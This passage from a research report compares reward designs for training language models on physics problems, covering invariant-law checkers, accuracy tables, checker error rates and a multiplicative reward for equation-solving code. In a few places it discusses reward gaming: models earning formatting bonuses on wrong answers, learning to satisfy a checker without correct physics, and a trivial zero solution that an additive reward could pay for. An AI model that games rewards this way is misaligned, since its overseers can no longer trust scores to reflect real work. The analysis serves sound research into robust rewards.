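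The ball problem shows how the tests can differ. The ball enters the quarter-circle of radius R at a speed of √(gR). Along the curve, gravity does −mgR of work and the electric force does 2mgR, so the kinetic energy rises by mgR and the final speed is √(3gR). One solution was right that the vertical forces cancel, but it left out the work done by the horizontal part of the electric force and so wrongly had the speed staying at √(gR).

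An energy test catches this error. A test that increases R by 10% and checks whether the speed rises by about 5% would miss it, because √(gR) and √(3gR) grow in the same proportion. A units check would also miss it.

A language model builds the checker for each problem by selecting from the 147 law templates and fitting them to the problem, using the reference reasoning and answers as a guide. This costs about half a cent per problem, but it works only for problems that already have a reference solution. The tests are therefore not invariant checks in the strict sense, and an overseer could not build them the same way for an open research question.

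### How much the tests helped

The researchers trained several models on PhysReason and tested them on 120 other problems from the same collection. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen3-VL:

| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Final answer only | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| Language-model judge | 32.6% | 37.1% |
| Description and answer | 43.0% | 44.0% |
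| Calculation and answer | 42.5% | 45.3% |
| All three | 44.8% | 47.9% |

The full reward beat the best alternative by 12.2 points with the smaller model and 10.8 with the larger one. Two more training runs with the larger model scored 47.3% and 49.1%, so the gain is unlikely to be specific to one run. With the full reward, the larger model also scored 15.2% on olympiad physics problems from another source, compared with 6.2% when trained on final answers only.

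Both models were about 12 points more accurate when the calculation tests were added to the answer reward, but this difference overstates the effect of the tests because the models' earlier training also differed. Before reinforcement learning, the models in the last three rows were trained on solutions in the two-part format, while the others were trained on the original solutions.

Two further experiments with the larger model help separate these effects. In the first, the model studied the two-part solutions but then trained with a language-model judge that compared its work with the reference. It scored only 32.9%, so the format does little without the new rewards. In the second, the model skipped the preparation and scored 37.3% when trained with the full reward and 31.4% when trained with the same judge. The rewards helped on their own, but by about 6 points, compared with about 15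 when each model also had its usual preparation.

No experiment separates the effect of the invariant tests from that of the other tests of the calculation, so the gain may come partly from tests of whether a solution is internally consistent.

The tests also gave the model more to learn from, because all eight answers to a problem earned the same reward less often. This happened 29.9% of the time with a reward for final answers only, and 9.3% of the time with the checker added.

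### What the checker got wrong

*Axiomatic World Modeling* reports that its checkers gave full marks to 89.7% of correct solutions that ran and no marks to 4.9%. It also reports a false-positive rate of 15.8%. If this means that 15.8% of wrong solutions passed every test, the detection rate was about 84%. That is far higher than for most checks in earlier sections, presumably because each checker was tailored to a problem with a known solution.

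Many solutions lost marks for reasons unrelated to physics. The checker gave 19.4% of all solutions a zero for the calculation, mainly because the translated code crashed or used variable names that the checker could not match.

In one false alarm, a model correctly solved a problem about a gas that is compressed, heated and cooled. The model defined work as work done on the gas, while the checker defined it as work done by the gas. Both conventions are valid, but they give work opposite signs, so the solution failed four of nine tests.

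In one false pass, the model had to find the bandwidth of an electrical circuit, which is the range of frequencies over which the circuit responds strongly. The model's calculation was correct, but its final answer gave the formula as R/(2L) instead of R/L, where R is the resistance and L the inductance. The checker tested the calculated value and not the written formula, so the solution got full marks for the calculation.

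The answer term penalises this kind of error, but it has the lowest weight. A solution with full marks for its description and calculation earns 0.8 even if all its final answers are wrong. The correct gas solution would earn about 0.82 if it got full marks for its description.

The published error rates are totals for the whole training run. They don't show whether wrong solutions passed more often towards the end, as they would if the model were learning to satisfy the checker without getting the physics right.

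### Why the two studies may disagree

Nobody has tried both rewards on the same model and problems, so any explanation of the opposite results is inference. The most likely explanation is that the rewards measure different things. The bonuses in *Physics-R1* depend on what a solution looks like, so a model can earn them by adding units and fractions to a wrong answer. A model that has to pass an energy test on its own calculation must produce numbers that fit the problem, which is much harder without getting most of the physics right.

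The reference solutions probably matter too, because the checkers in *Axiomatic World Modeling* contain information about how to solve each problem, and their tests may work partly as a detailed answer key. An invariant check without that information might help less.

Extra rewards also had less room to improve results in *Physics-R1*. It removed training problems that the model always or never solved, and it compared 16 answers to each problem. More of its groups of answers therefore probably included both right and wrong ones, and a plain reward works well on such mixed groups. In *Axiomatic World Modeling*, which used eight answers per problem, training on final answers alone raised PhysReason scores by only 2 to 3 points.

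The two papers' scores are not comparable because *Physics-R1* counted a PhysReason problem as solved only if every part was correct, while *Axiomatic World Modeling* gave credit for each correct part.

A direct test would replace the law tests in *Axiomatic World Modeling* with the bonuses for units and fractions and leave everything else unchanged. If the gain disappears, the law tests were probably responsible for it.

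### Multiplying the terms

Both of these rewards add their terms together, so a wrong solution can collect points for other qualities. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* multiplies them instead. It trains models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, with the reward

V × exp(−e/T₁) × exp(−r/T₂)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in an array of the right shape, and 0 otherwise. The relative error e compares the program's output with a hidden reference solution. The last factor depends on r, the relative difference between the equation's residual for the program's output and its residual for the reference solution. T₁ and T₂ set how quickly the reward falls as e and r grow.

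The false solution mentioned earlier, which is zero everywhere, shows why it matters that the reward multiplies its factors. This solution has zero residual but 100% error. If T₁ is 0.1, the accuracy factor is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so the program receives almost no reward despite the zero residual. If the reward instead added a term for small residuals, the program could still be rewarded for this solution.

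The residual factor would penalise this solution too. The reference solution has a small residual, and the reward falls if a program's residual is much smaller or larger than that. A program more accurate than the reference could therefore also lose reward.

The researchers first trained models on example programs for eight kinds of equation, then applied the reward. With eight attempts, a test case counts as solved if at least one of the eight programs solves it.

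| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, after training | 68% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, after training | 89% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extra training | 24% | 50% |

The trained models had been trained specifically on these kinds of equation and Sonnet 4.5 had not, so the comparison shows the value of specialised training more than general ability. Sonnet 4.5 is also no longer among the strongest models. Ten equations that were not in the training data provide a better test. On these, the 7B model solved 28% of cases with eight attempts after training on the example programs, and 57% after reinforcement learning.

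A separate experiment with the 7B model shows that a successful run (V) is a weak reward on its own. The model trained with V alone solved 58% of cases on the familiar equations in one attempt, and adding the accuracy factor raised this to 71%. The accuracy factor needs a reference solution, so this gain is not evidence for invariant checks.

The residual factor is closer to an invariant check, and its contribution is unclear. On the familiar equations, the model trained with the full reward did no better than the one trained without the residual (68% and 71% with one attempt). On the ten new equations, it solved 57% of cases with eight attempts, compared with 33% without the residual. The residual may therefore help models with unfamiliar equations, but these figures come from separate experiments that may have differed in other ways.
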